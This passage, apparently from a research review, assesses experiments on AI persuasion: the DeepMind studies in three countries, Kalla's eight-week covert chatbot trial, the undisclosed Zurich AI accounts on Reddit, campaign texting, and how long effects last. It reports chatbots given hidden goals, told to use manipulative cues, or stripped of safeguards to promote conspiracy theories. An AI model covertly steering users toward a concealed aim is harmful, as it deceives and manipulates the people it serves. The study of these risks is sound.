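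However, many of the effects were close to zero everywhere, so little variation between countries would be expected. The median effect was 0.60 standard deviations in the original studies and 0.15 in the replications. Most of the findings that did vary had some of the largest effects, and AI persuasion effects are large by the standards of this literature.

In 2024 Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues, a team that included all three originators of the WEIRD critique, published a reply, *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*. It points out that 39% of the participants were from the United States and that the samples came from universities and Mechanical Turk. Students in different countries may have more in common with one another than with people in their own country who never went to school.

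They also used an index of cultural distance based on answers to the World Values Survey. In *A Problem in Theory and More*, a preprint of the reply, Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues report that the average participant's country was 0.062 from the United States on this index, closer than Germany (0.069). In their simulations, a project with this design had little power to detect cultural differences.

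When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues reanalysed the Many Labs 2 data with better measures of culture, the cultural differences grew slightly but the conclusions stayed much the same. Many Labs 2 is therefore decent evidence that results carry over from one university or online panel to another. It is still weak evidence about people whom neither reaches, because a reanalysis cannot add them to the sample.

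### Google DeepMind's experiments in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the most direct comparison of AI influence across countries and subjects. Their nine studies covered public policy, finance and health in each of three countries. 3,590 people took part in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India, all recruited through platforms for paid online work.

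About a third of the participants read the one-sided flip cards, and the rest talked to the AI for at least five turns. The researchers call it explicit steering when they instructed the AI to use manipulative cues, and non-explicit steering when they gave it only its hidden goal.

Participants rated a policy, divided a hypothetical sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. Those who began neutral or on the side being argued for counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least halfway from their first answer to that side's end of the scale. Those who began on the other side counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. Participants could then take two actions, one of which cost money. The table gives the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the paper's counts across all three countries.

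| Outcome | Flip cards | AI with hidden goal only | AI also told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated from bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Finance:** belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
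| Invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| **Health:** belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The researchers describe the AI as highly effective in finance, less so in policy and least effective in health. They base this on odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome after talking to the AI with the odds after reading the cards. For strengthened beliefs under explicit steering, the odds ratio was 4.76 in finance and 1.04 in health. But the AI strengthened the beliefs of a larger share of people in health (59%) than in finance (49%). The odds ratio was higher in finance because the cards strengthened far fewer people's beliefs there than in health. The figures for flipped beliefs support the ranking better, because the AI itself flipped a larger share of people's beliefs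 in finance.

**Countries.** Outcomes differed between countries on all 12 measures. Of the 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States, 22 were significant. The two exceptions were comparisons between India and Britain on rates of flipped belief, one in policy and one in finance. Britain and the United States were more alike. According to the main text, 9 of 14 comparisons between them were not significant, but the appendix lists 12 comparisons, of which 7 were not significant.

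For these tests, however, the researchers pooled the three conditions, counting people who had only read flip cards together with those who had talked to the AI. The tests therefore compare how often an outcome occurred in each country, not how much the AI changed it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 35% of Indians sign a petition after reading the cards and 45% after talking to the AI, while the British figures are 15% and 25%. The signing rates differ by 20 points between the countries, but the AI's effect is 10 points in both.

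A comparison of effects would subtract the card result from the AI result within each country and then compare those differences between countries. This could matter a great deal because Indian participants may have been readier to agree to a request, whatever they had read. In policy and health, they committed to actions more often than the others, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues are probably right to advise testing in each country, but the pooled tests don't show that the AI's influence differs between countries.

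The materials also differed between countries. The policies were of national interest in each country, such as a reform of farm subsidies in India, and Indian participants chose between Indian funds. A difference in results between India and Britain could therefore come from the people, the topics or both. The multi-country election experiments have the same limitation because the candidates also differed by country.

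In the policy chats, explicit steering more than tripled the share of replies with manipulative cues but raised the share of beliefs that flipped by only about three percentage points. Across all three domains, 9 of the 12 outcomes did not differ significantly between the two AI conditions. Akbulut and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to measure the frequency of cues and their success separately.

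The practical advice is sound, but the data do not rule out a small benefit from manipulation. All 12 outcomes were at least slightly more common under explicit steering, and three of the differences were significant. The link between cues and outcomes is also hard to measure, because the language model that judged the replies made mistakes. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on difficult ones selected to test it. Such errors would make any real relationship between cues and belief change look weaker. The researchers validated the judge only on policy conversations, so there are no cue rates for finance and health.

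### Topics as a sample

The policy participants in each country discussed one of only three policies. If the aim is to learn about AI persuasion on policy in general, those three are a very small sample of topics, just as the participants are a sample of people. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the AI's effect was about 50% larger on college tuition for immigrants than on the minimum wage.

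A random-effects model takes this variation into account. It treats the true effect on topic $j$ as

$$\tau_j = \mu + u_j,$$

where $\mu$ is the average effect over all the topics of interest and $u_j$ is the amount by which topic $j$ departs from it. If $\omega$ is the standard deviation of these departures, $J$ is the number of topics and $s$ is the usual standard error due to sampling people, the standard error of the estimated average is

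$$\sqrt{s^2 + \frac{\omega^2}{J}}.$$

An analysis that ignores topics leaves out the second term. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the effect varies between topics with a standard deviation of 5 points.

| Topics | People per condition | Standard error ignoring topics | Standard error with topics as a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
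| 30 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Recruiting ten times as many people barely reduces the error, while using ten times as many topics cuts it by more than half. With only three topics, researchers would also estimate $\omega$ very poorly. Once that uncertainty is included, the 95% interval in the first row extends about 13 points in each direction.

The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between countries. If researchers test three topics in Britain and three others in India, and $\omega$ is again 5 points, the choice of topics alone gives the difference between the countries a standard error of $5\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 4 points.

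A random-effects model treats a study's topics as a random draw from the topics of interest, but researchers tend to choose issues on which opinions can change. The model does not correct for this, so its wider interval applies to other issues researchers might have chosen, which may not be the ones users bring up. The 707 stances in the 2025 British experiments are a far better sample than three policies, but all of them are political.

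An average over many topics can also be a poor guide to any one of them. With $\omega$ at 5 points, the effect on a new topic could be 10 points above or below the average, even if researchers know that average precisely, so a developer worried about advice on debt needs experiments on that topic.

### Choices with more at stake

Researchers have begun to study decisions that matter more to people than their rating of a policy. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants were more easily influenced in financial decisions than in emotional ones. The researchers suspect that people over-trust an AI on quantitative questions because it seems objective. An AI with only a hidden goal influenced decisions nearly as much as one that also used established psychological strategies. Both findings resemble those of the DeepMind experiments, where the AI flipped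 the most beliefs in finance and explicit steering added little.

The agreement is encouraging, but the sums are tiny. Akbulut and colleagues told American participants that a bad result could cost them half of a $1 stake. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an experiment on household spending, uses a shopping task that mirrors online retail, because researchers had hardly studied AI persuasion with large catalogues, realistic interfaces and genuine purchases. Many other studies ask only what people intend to do. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* recommends observing actual or incentivised choices where possible, since these are stronger evidence of influence on behaviour.

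Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it. Because each participant chose the theory, the experiments covered far more topics than a researcher would usually pick, and the effects varied by topic.

The first experiment, with 1,092 participants, used a version of GPT-4o from which researchers had removed nearly all the safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. Although these average effects were similar in size, arguing against the theory shifted 16% of participants by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguing in favour.

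The standard version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracies just as readily, and raised belief by 11.9 points. In a third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief by only 4.6 points when promoting conspiracies, but still lowered it by about 11 when debunking them. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. A deployed system's effect therefore depends heavily on what its developer lets it argue, and an experiment on models with different instructions cannot measure that effect by sampling more people.

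These results apply to people who were unsure. Costello and colleagues chose them because committed believers and sceptics differ in many ways that would confound a comparison of the two directions. Someone who starts at 55 out of 100 also has room to move either way. The experiments do not show whether an AI could push a convinced believer further, and such a person might be the most likely to ask a chatbot about the theory.

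### The quality of panel data

Coppock notes that people on Mechanical Turk often complete dozens of academic surveys in a week, which has led to worries that they are unusually savvy or inclined to give researchers the answers they seem to want. Coppock's replications suggest that this did not badly distort older survey experiments.

Experience with earlier studies could matter more when the persuader is an AI, because researchers usually reveal the deception at the end. Participants who learn that a friendly chatbot had a hidden goal may suspect the next one. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, the chatbot persuaded people about half as much if they had read its instructions beforehand. A panel with many suspicious participants would understate the effect on users who trust the chatbot.

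Inattentive participants also tend to make effects look smaller. If 15% of participants pay no attention and the AI moves everyone else by 10 points, the measured effect is 8.5 points. Without a neutral control group, inattention can instead make effects look larger. If participants rate a policy at 20 out of 100 before a chat in its favour, those who answer at random afterwards will average about 50, an apparent gain of 30 points. If one in ten does this, the group's average rises by 3 points without any persuasion. A control group with the same share of careless participants shows the same rise, so subtracting its change removes the error.

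Attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular answer, catch some careless people. They are less useful against participants who have a language model answer for them, since the model processes every word. The model's answers can also bias the results. The experiment will overstate how easily people change their minds if those answers shift readily in response to good arguments, and understate it if they stay fixed. A control group does not solve this, because the model may respond to the persuasive chat and not to the neutral one, in which case the measured effect partly reflects one AI's influence on another.

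If many panel members let an AI reply for them, the panel could give a misleading picture of the persuader's behaviour as well as its effect. In the DeepMind study, the researchers recruited people and also had language models play participants. In the simulated chats, 64.5% of the persuader's replies contained manipulative cues under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering, more than twice the rates in chats with people. Akbulut and colleagues think the gap probably arises because simulated participants interact differently from real ones.

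## Field experiments and campaign records, where people can ignore the AI

Outside a paid study, people can close the chat, and most of the time they can avoid politics altogether. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports an experiment that left participants this freedom. Kalla, a political scientist at Yale, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

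- For eight weeks, they had a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- They had an unmodified chatbot.
- They had an unmodified chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, covert persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the overt conversation by 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbot users don't have to take part in an openly persuasive conversation.

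Unusually stubborn participants or a policy that was hard to argue about are unlikely to explain the small effect, because people from the same pool moved 21 points on the same policy after the overt conversation. The covert chatbot also argued against each person's own view, and in the 2025 British experiments the people who disagreed at the start moved furthest.

The sample is large enough to rule out a covert effect close to the overt one. If the three groups were about equal in size, the standard error of the difference between two of them is at most about 0.04 standard deviations. The covert effect could then be zero, or as high as about 0.12 standard deviations, a third of the overt effect.

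### Why the covert chatbot achieved so little

Kalla's estimate is an intention-to-treat effect, meaning an average over everyone assigned the covert chatbot, including anyone who never mentioned the policy. It could be small because the topic rarely came up, or because the covert arguments were weak when it did.

The observed averages could arise if only 5% to 9% of participants encountered the covert arguments (1/21 on one measure and 0.034/0.36 on the other) and the arguments worked as well on them as the overt conversation did. At the other extreme, every participant encountered the arguments, but they were ten to twenty times weaker than the overt conversation. On a subject that users raise all the time, such as their health or their debts, a covert persuader could be as effective as an overt one in the first case but would still achieve very little in the second. Telling the cases apart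 requires knowing how often the policy came up and for how many people.

Secrecy is an unlikely cause of the weakness. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, people who knew about the chatbot's persuasive purpose changed their views about half as much as those who did not, so hiding the purpose should have helped. But hiding it also limits how forcefully a chatbot can argue. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models explicitly told to argue for a side with models that simply provide information. The instructions to argue sharply increased persuasion. Informational chats had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. A covert persuader has to pass for an ordinary assistant, so its effect probably falls between the two.

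Timing may also explain some of the gap. The overt conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use, while the effect of a covert argument in the second week had time to fade before the study ended.

The experiment also covered a single economic policy. A different one might have come up more often or been easier to argue about, and the covert result depends on both how often people hear the arguments and how they respond. Other people might behave differently from the participants, since someone willing to use a researcher's chatbot for eight weeks is not a typical citizen and may keep personal or political questions for a different assistant.

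Kalla's conclusion is well supported for people who don't want to discuss politics with a chatbot. Some people do want to, and for them the overt condition is the better guide to how a chatbot could affect their views. A one-point effect can also matter, since a company that covertly argued for a policy to 100 million users would gain the policy a million supporters.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

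The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps in a 1992 book. A person first has to receive a message, and then accepts or rejects it. If $r$ is the share of the targeted people who receive the message and $\tau_r$ is its average effect on them, the average effect on everyone targeted is

$$\tau_{\text{all}} = r \times \tau_r.$$

A panel experiment sets $r$ close to 1 by paying people, so it measures only acceptance. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to estimate both steps. In two survey experiments on Prolific with 10,417 participants, they first compared versions of Claude from 2024 and early 2025 with videos of people making the same case. The chatbots were about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher, and no more persuasive than campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds.

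The team then bought adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot. One version offered a $1 reward. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot, so $r$ was about 0.9%. The researchers did not measure whether these 73 people changed their minds. They assumed an effect of five percentage points, roughly what remained of the effect in their first Prolific experiment after five weeks. On that assumption, the average effect on everyone who saw the advert would be 0.044 percentage points.

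For comparison, the researchers considered YouTube video adverts that viewers cannot skip. Nearly everyone shown such an advert receives the message in some sense, but many pay little attention. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how large the advert's effect would be relative to its effect in a survey experiment. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. They used the lowest answer, which reduces a lasting effect of five points to 0.05 points. On these estimates, the chatbot and the video have almost the same average effect per person reached, although the chatbot persuades a few people a good deal and the video is assumed to persuade many people very slightly.

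### The cost of persuading one voter

The cost of one additional supporter is the cost of reaching a person divided by the effect on that person. The first three columns of figures below come from Chen and colleagues. The last column uses the median expert's 14% in place of both their 1% for videos and their 100% for chatbots whose users are recruited through adverts.

| Method | Cost per view or chat | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter | Same, with effects at 14% of the survey's |
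|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube video | $0.05 | 0.05 points | **$100** | $7 |
| Chatbot, through an unpaid Meta invitation | $3.68 | 5 points | **$74** | $526 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta invitation with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 points | **$53** | $377 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | **$48** | $48 |

The researchers' figures make chatbots look cheaper than video adverts, but the ranking depends almost entirely on the discount and the price of video views. They used $50 per thousand views, an estimate from practitioners who had bought adverts in the 2024 election season, while Google's data gave $2.70 to $8.10. At Google's prices, even the 1% assumption gives a cost of $5 to $16 per persuaded voter.

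Applying the same 14% to chatbots is probably too harsh, since the experts were thinking of people waiting for a video to end, while someone who answers an invitation and types two messages is paying some attention. Some discount is still needed. The team compared transcripts and found that people on Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* adds that participants knew they were in a scientific study, which may have made the AI seem more neutral than a campaign's chatbot would.

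The Prolific row needs no downward adjustment, because a campaign that recruited there would be repeating the experiment. But Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would win about 5,500 supporters. Showing the paid Meta invitation to 130 million adults would win about 57,000 if the response rate held up. It might not, because people tend to respond better to a university than to other senders. The researchers concluded in 2025 that conventional campaigning was much easier to scale up.

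Models have improved since then, and in the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, AI conversations moved opinion on in-state tuition about 50% more than an advert did. If the lasting effects differ in the same proportion, the cost of persuading a voter by chatbot falls by about a third. But better arguments won't get more people to answer the invitation unless word spreads that the conversations are worth having.

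### Designs that let people choose

A researcher can let people choose whether to talk to the AI and still keep the advantages of random assignment. One way is to assign participants to three groups. The first has to have the persuasive conversation, the second has to have a neutral one, and the third may pick either. Let $\pi$ be the share of the third group that picks the persuasive conversation, and $\tau_c$ the effect on people who would pick it. Everyone else in that group has a neutral conversation and is unaffected, so the third group finishes above the second by $\pi\tau_c$ on average. This gives

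$$\tau_c = \frac{\bar{Y}_{\text{free}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{neutral}}}{\pi},$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is a group's average final rating. The effect on people who would avoid the conversation, $\tau_a$, then follows from the effect in the first group, which is $\tau = \pi\tau_c + (1-\pi)\tau_a$.

Suppose the compulsory conversation moves people by 10 points, 20% of the third group choose it, and that group finishes 1 point above the neutral group. The conversation then moves the choosers by 5 points and would move the avoiders by 11.25, so the standard panel estimate is double the effect on the choosers. If the third group had instead finished 3 points above the neutral group, the effect on the choosers would be 15 points, and the panel estimate would be too low for them. The method assumes that being offered a choice does not itself affect opinions.

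Kalla's experiment does not fully separate these quantities, because the covert and overt conditions differed both in what the chatbot wrote and in what participants could avoid. An extra group that could accept or decline the overt conversation would have isolated the effect of choice.

Testing invitations in the field is much harder because so few people accept them. If 0.9% respond, as on Meta, and the effect on them is 5 points on a rating with a standard deviation of 20, the average effect of sending an invitation is 0.045 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, a researcher would need about three million people in each group, all of whom would have to answer a survey. A researcher could instead wait until someone replies and then randomly assign the chatbot to argue or make neutral conversation, which would require only about 250 repliers per group. The result applies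 only to people who reply, but multiplying it by the reply rate gives the effect of the whole campaign.

### Earlier experiments on campaign contact

Political scientists have tested conventional campaigning in the field for decades. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 field experiments and found that contact and advertising, on average, did not change which candidate Americans chose in general elections. They added nine new experiments, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold, and the average effect was again zero.

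Researchers found persuasion in two uncommon situations. In one, a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had invested heavily in identifying voters it could persuade. In the other, the campaign contacted people long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, though it later faded.

The first exception shows how much targeting can matter. Working America, the organisation that ran the nine experiments, tested its canvassing early in the race and used the results to decide whom to visit. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading*, report that in one state this approach gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. An AI that talks to thousands of people a day could run such tests quickly, so we can't safely assume that every future campaign will have no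 effect.

These experiments are about choosing between candidates, usually with party labels, whereas many panel experiments are about policies on which people have weaker views. Lin and colleagues found the same difference with AI in the United States, where preferences between Harris and Trump moved by only a few points. An average effect of zero among people whom canvassers contacted in person also suggests that attention is not the only obstacle, since people who decided months earlier may listen without changing their minds.

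### Phone calls by AI

AI phone calls might reduce the problem of attention, since a ringing phone is harder to overlook than an advert. The political scientist Ethan Busby and colleagues tested live AI calls in a study published in *PNAS*. Dolan (2026) reports in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more* that the team recruited about 4,300 American adults through Verasight, a survey platform, in May and June 2025. Participants filled in a questionnaire on government spending on defence and on aid to the poor. The researchers then assigned them to discuss one of these subjects with an AI that had either a male-sounding or a female-sounding voice.

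The AI used the same prompt with male- and female-sounding voices, so the team could vary the speaker's apparent gender while keeping the style of argument constant, which is very hard to do with human callers. The voice made no meaningful difference overall. People changed their views more on defence than on aid to the poor, and women tended to be more open to changing their minds than men. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the research group's own summary, adds that female-sounding voices did worse when they took positions at odds with gender stereotypes, but male-sounding voices did not.

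However, the participants had joined a survey platform and answered a questionnaire on the same issues before the calls, so $r$ was again close to 1. The study extends the panel evidence from typing to speech, but it does not measure how many people would stay on the line if an AI called them unexpectedly.

Unwanted contact may also harm a campaign. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most studies ignore whether people consider such outreach legitimate. Their experiment with 1,800 people in the United States and Britain found penalties both for trying to persuade and for using AI to do it. A panel study that measures only opinions about the policy would miss such penalties.

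### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich went to the opposite extreme from a paid panel and experimented on people who did not know they were in a study. Between November 2024 and March 2025 they ran AI-powered accounts in r/ChangeMyView, a forum on the website Reddit with almost four million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to challenge it. If a reply changes their view, they award it a "delta". *Can AI Change Your View?*, the team's short anonymous summary, describes three versions of the AI:

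| Version | What the AI had to work with | Replies awarded a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% |
| Personalised | The post, plus the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments | 18% |
| Community-aligned | The post, with a model trained on past replies that had won deltas | 9% |
| Human users, for comparison | | 3% |

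For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, had a language model pick the best in a knockout tournament, and posted the winner after a delay of 10 minutes to three hours.

The accounts did not reveal that an AI was writing. The people they argued with had not agreed to take part, and in the personalised condition the researchers profiled them without asking. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and the team planned to tell the community only after it ended. A researcher read each reply to screen out harmful content, but this did not replace consent. Participants in panel experiments agree to be studied, even if they aren't told the purpose, and can withdraw. The forum's moderators called the study an unauthorised experiment, and *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the AI's tactics, refers to it as discontinued.

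The figures are also poor evidence. The AI replied to 1,061 posts, but the team discarded every post that its author or a moderator later deleted, which left 478. People may well delete a post because of how the argument went. If none of the deleted posts would have earned a delta, and deletions were equally common in every condition, the generic version's success rate would be about 8% instead of 17%.

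The comparison with humans is also flawed because the team did not randomly assign posts to humans or the AI. The human success rate includes direct replies from everyone who commented, even people who quickly wrote a single sentence. The AI replied only in discussions that passed a suitability filter, and it posted the best of 16 drafts. The team also compared the AI's success rate with those of individual users who had posted at least 30 comments, which is fairer to the humans but does not correct for the selection of posts.

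A delta is also an unusual measure of persuasion, because members award it publicly, as a courtesy, in a forum where they come to have their minds changed. There are no ratings from before and after the exchange from which to calculate an effect. Researchers randomly assigned the three AI versions, and the small advantage of personalisation agrees with the 0.4 points in the British data, but the deletions cast doubt even on that comparison. The study therefore adds very little to the evidence from consenting participants, and it provides no evidence about people who would rather not argue.

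### Replies to campaign texts

During the 2026 midterm elections, American campaigns used AI to exchange text messages with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how they give a language model approved material and instructions for engaging people. The model can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. According to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, a typical product, Convos, sends mass texts in the hope that some recipients will start a conversation.

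Few people reply to AI texting campaigns. Before a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, a group called Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that a little over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%. CMOtech reports a 2% response to nearly 71,000 texts in another campaign. It also reports a best result of 4.77%, which the companies involved called nearly five times the industry standard. That implies a standard of about 1%.

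In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political gives a higher figure, saying that 5–10% of people respond. But the partner also mentions 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, or about one conversation per 100 texts. Both statements can be true if the firm texts people several times, or if many replies are too short to count as conversations. Firms selling these products have good reason to quote their best figures, so the low rates are fairly believable.

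Among people who reply, some stay for a long time. Vector Political's estimate is that 10–20% of them exchange ten or more texts. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in which 1.7% of voters responded and 10–20% of those kept going for an hour or more. (An hour of texting may contain only a few minutes of attention.)

Multiplying the share of people who engage by the effect on them gives a rough estimate of what such a campaign could achieve. If all of the 1.7% who replied moved 21 points, as participants in Kalla's overt condition did, the average effect on everyone texted would be 0.36 points. If only those who stayed for an hour moved that far, it would be about 0.05 points. Both estimates may be too high, because people who answer a campaign's text may already support the candidate or want to complain.

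The records show how many people take up an offer to talk (reception), which is the kind of user data the transport formula for engagement requires. They do not show whether anyone changed their mind. To find out, when people reply, the firms could randomly assign some of them to a chatbot that only answers practical questions about voting, then survey both groups.

### What election results can and cannot reveal

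Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in everyday life as in experiments, the effects should be visible by now. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention, whereas voters ignore most of what campaigns send them. The reply rates and Kalla's experiment support this part of the argument.

Some foreign influence operations that used AI also failed to get people's attention. OpenAI's first report on groups using ChatGPT for covert propaganda covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such material spreads. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, so it might be missing more skilful ones.

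Tadepalli finds the election results most compelling. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, about 90% of it on the Republican side. Tadepalli reasons that if the adverts had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

This comparison is weak evidence. The large effects in experiments come from conversations with AI, whereas these were AI-generated adverts. Anyone the adverts persuaded in September would have told pollsters so in October, leaving no gap between the last polls and the result. Republicans might also have done worse without the adverts, and a party may spend more because it expects to lose. Similarly, a Democratic victory after a campaign of AI texts would not by itself show that the texts worked.

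Even a real effect would be too small to see in the election result. Suppose one party texts a fifth of all voters and gains the 0.36 points calculated above among them. Its share of the total vote rises by 0.07 points, far less than the polls' error of about four points, even though the AI moved every person who replied by 21 points. The lack of a visible swing is therefore consistent with AI conversations persuading nobody or nearly everyone who has them.

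Campaigns may also have used AI in ways that outsiders have not noticed. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) describes how Donald Trump's 2016 campaign publicly dismissed data-driven strategy and seemed far behind on advertising. Its heavy reliance on digital adverts and voters' social media data became known only later.

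## Studies that follow the same people over weeks and months

Nearly all persuasion experiments end within an hour. To predict what happens to someone who uses an AI system every day, researchers need to know how long the effect of one conversation lasts and what further conversations add. They have decent data on how long effects last. They have also run several long trials of repeated chatbot use, but most measured loneliness or attachment rather than changes of opinion.

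### What remains of a single conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) surveyed participants again one month after their chats with GPT-4o. By then, 36% of the first chat's immediate effect remained, and 42% of the second's.

Much less of the effect remained in the 2026 comparison with human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 of 4,055 (69%) responded. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 14% of its original size. The 95% interval for the remaining effect is 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3% to 26% of the original. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

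Nearly a third of participants did not return, and they may have differed from those who did. People who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human returned at similar rates, and the AI's lead remained after several corrections for drop-out. These checks give more support to the comparison between AI and humans than to the 1.9-point figure.

About four and a half months after the Save the Children experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus and could again give some of it away. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations. The AI's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7% of the bonus to 1.4%, with an interval from −2.2% to 5.0%.

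Together, the opinion results suggest that effects fade quickly at first and then slowly. If 60% of an effect disappeared every month, only 1% would be left after five months, far less than the observed 14%. This inference is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

Lin and colleagues recontacted participants in their American election experiment more than a month later and estimated that 34% of the effect on candidate preference remained. About 16% of participants did not return. If the effect is assumed to have vanished in all of them, the estimate falls to 25%. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, cites the remaining third as evidence that the initial shifts were not volatile.

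That figure is less secure than it looks because it comes from a regression that uses each person's immediate change to predict their change at follow-up, not from a direct comparison of the randomised groups. The team chose the regression because small effects are hard to detect. In their simulations, it gave a significant result 85% of the time, versus 41% for the direct comparison.

However, the simulated participants reported their opinions without error before and after the chat, and real people do not. Suppose the chat had no effect, and each rating was a person's settled view plus random error, with the error making up a tenth of the variance. The second rating would still help predict the third, because it adds information about the settled view. The regression would then wrongly indicate that about 47% of an effect had survived.

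Comparing the randomised groups avoids this problem. In that comparison, 26% of the initial effect on candidate preference remained, but this remaining effect was not significantly different from zero. On voting intentions, the pro-Harris AI still had an effect of about three points on the share who would vote for Harris and zero effect on the share who would vote for Trump. The follow-up is therefore consistent with the British one-month results, but is weak evidence by itself.

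### Moral judgements after two weeks

A small experiment in Hong Kong appeared to find an effect that grew with time. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. Participants discussed four acts with a chatbot that tried to shift their judgement and four with one that made neutral conversation. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated the act above the midpoint, and for strictness if they had rated it below. Forty-seven people returned after about two weeks.

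Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating of the acts fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately and to 6.81 two weeks later. But ratings of the control acts also fell between the second and third surveys. After subtracting the change in the control ratings, the effect was 0.47 points at both times. Where the chatbot argued for strictness, the effect rose from 1.25 to 1.52 points, but that analysis included only 26 people and the increase was not significant.

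The results therefore suggest that the shift lasted for two weeks, but not that it grew. Part of the shift may be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to be followed by more moderate ones, although Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this out. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and the control ratings would not show much of this tendency because they began near the middle.

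### A model of repeated conversations

Suppose that each conversation moves a person $d$ points towards the AI's position, and that a share $r$ of the accumulated effect survives until the next conversation. The total effect immediately after conversation $n$ is then

$$T_n = d + rT_{n-1} = d\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}.$$

As the number of conversations grows, $r^n$ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches $d/(1-r)$. The table shows the total for conversations that each add 8 points.

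| Conversations | Total if 40% survives | Total if 90% survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 11 | 15 |
| 5 | 13 | 33 |
| 10 | 13 | 52 |
| Limit | **13** | **80** |

An experiment with one conversation would give a result of 8 points in both cases. It measures $d$ but gives no information about $r$, which makes a sixfold difference to the limit.

A follow-up survey estimates $r$ only for the interval it covers. The one-month results suggest an $r$ of about 0.4 for a person whom an AI tries to persuade once a month. For a daily user, $r$ is the share of the effect that remains after one day, which these follow-ups did not measure. If the effect faded at a steady rate, 40% remaining after a month would mean 97% remaining after a day, and the limit would be more than 250 points on a 100-point scale.

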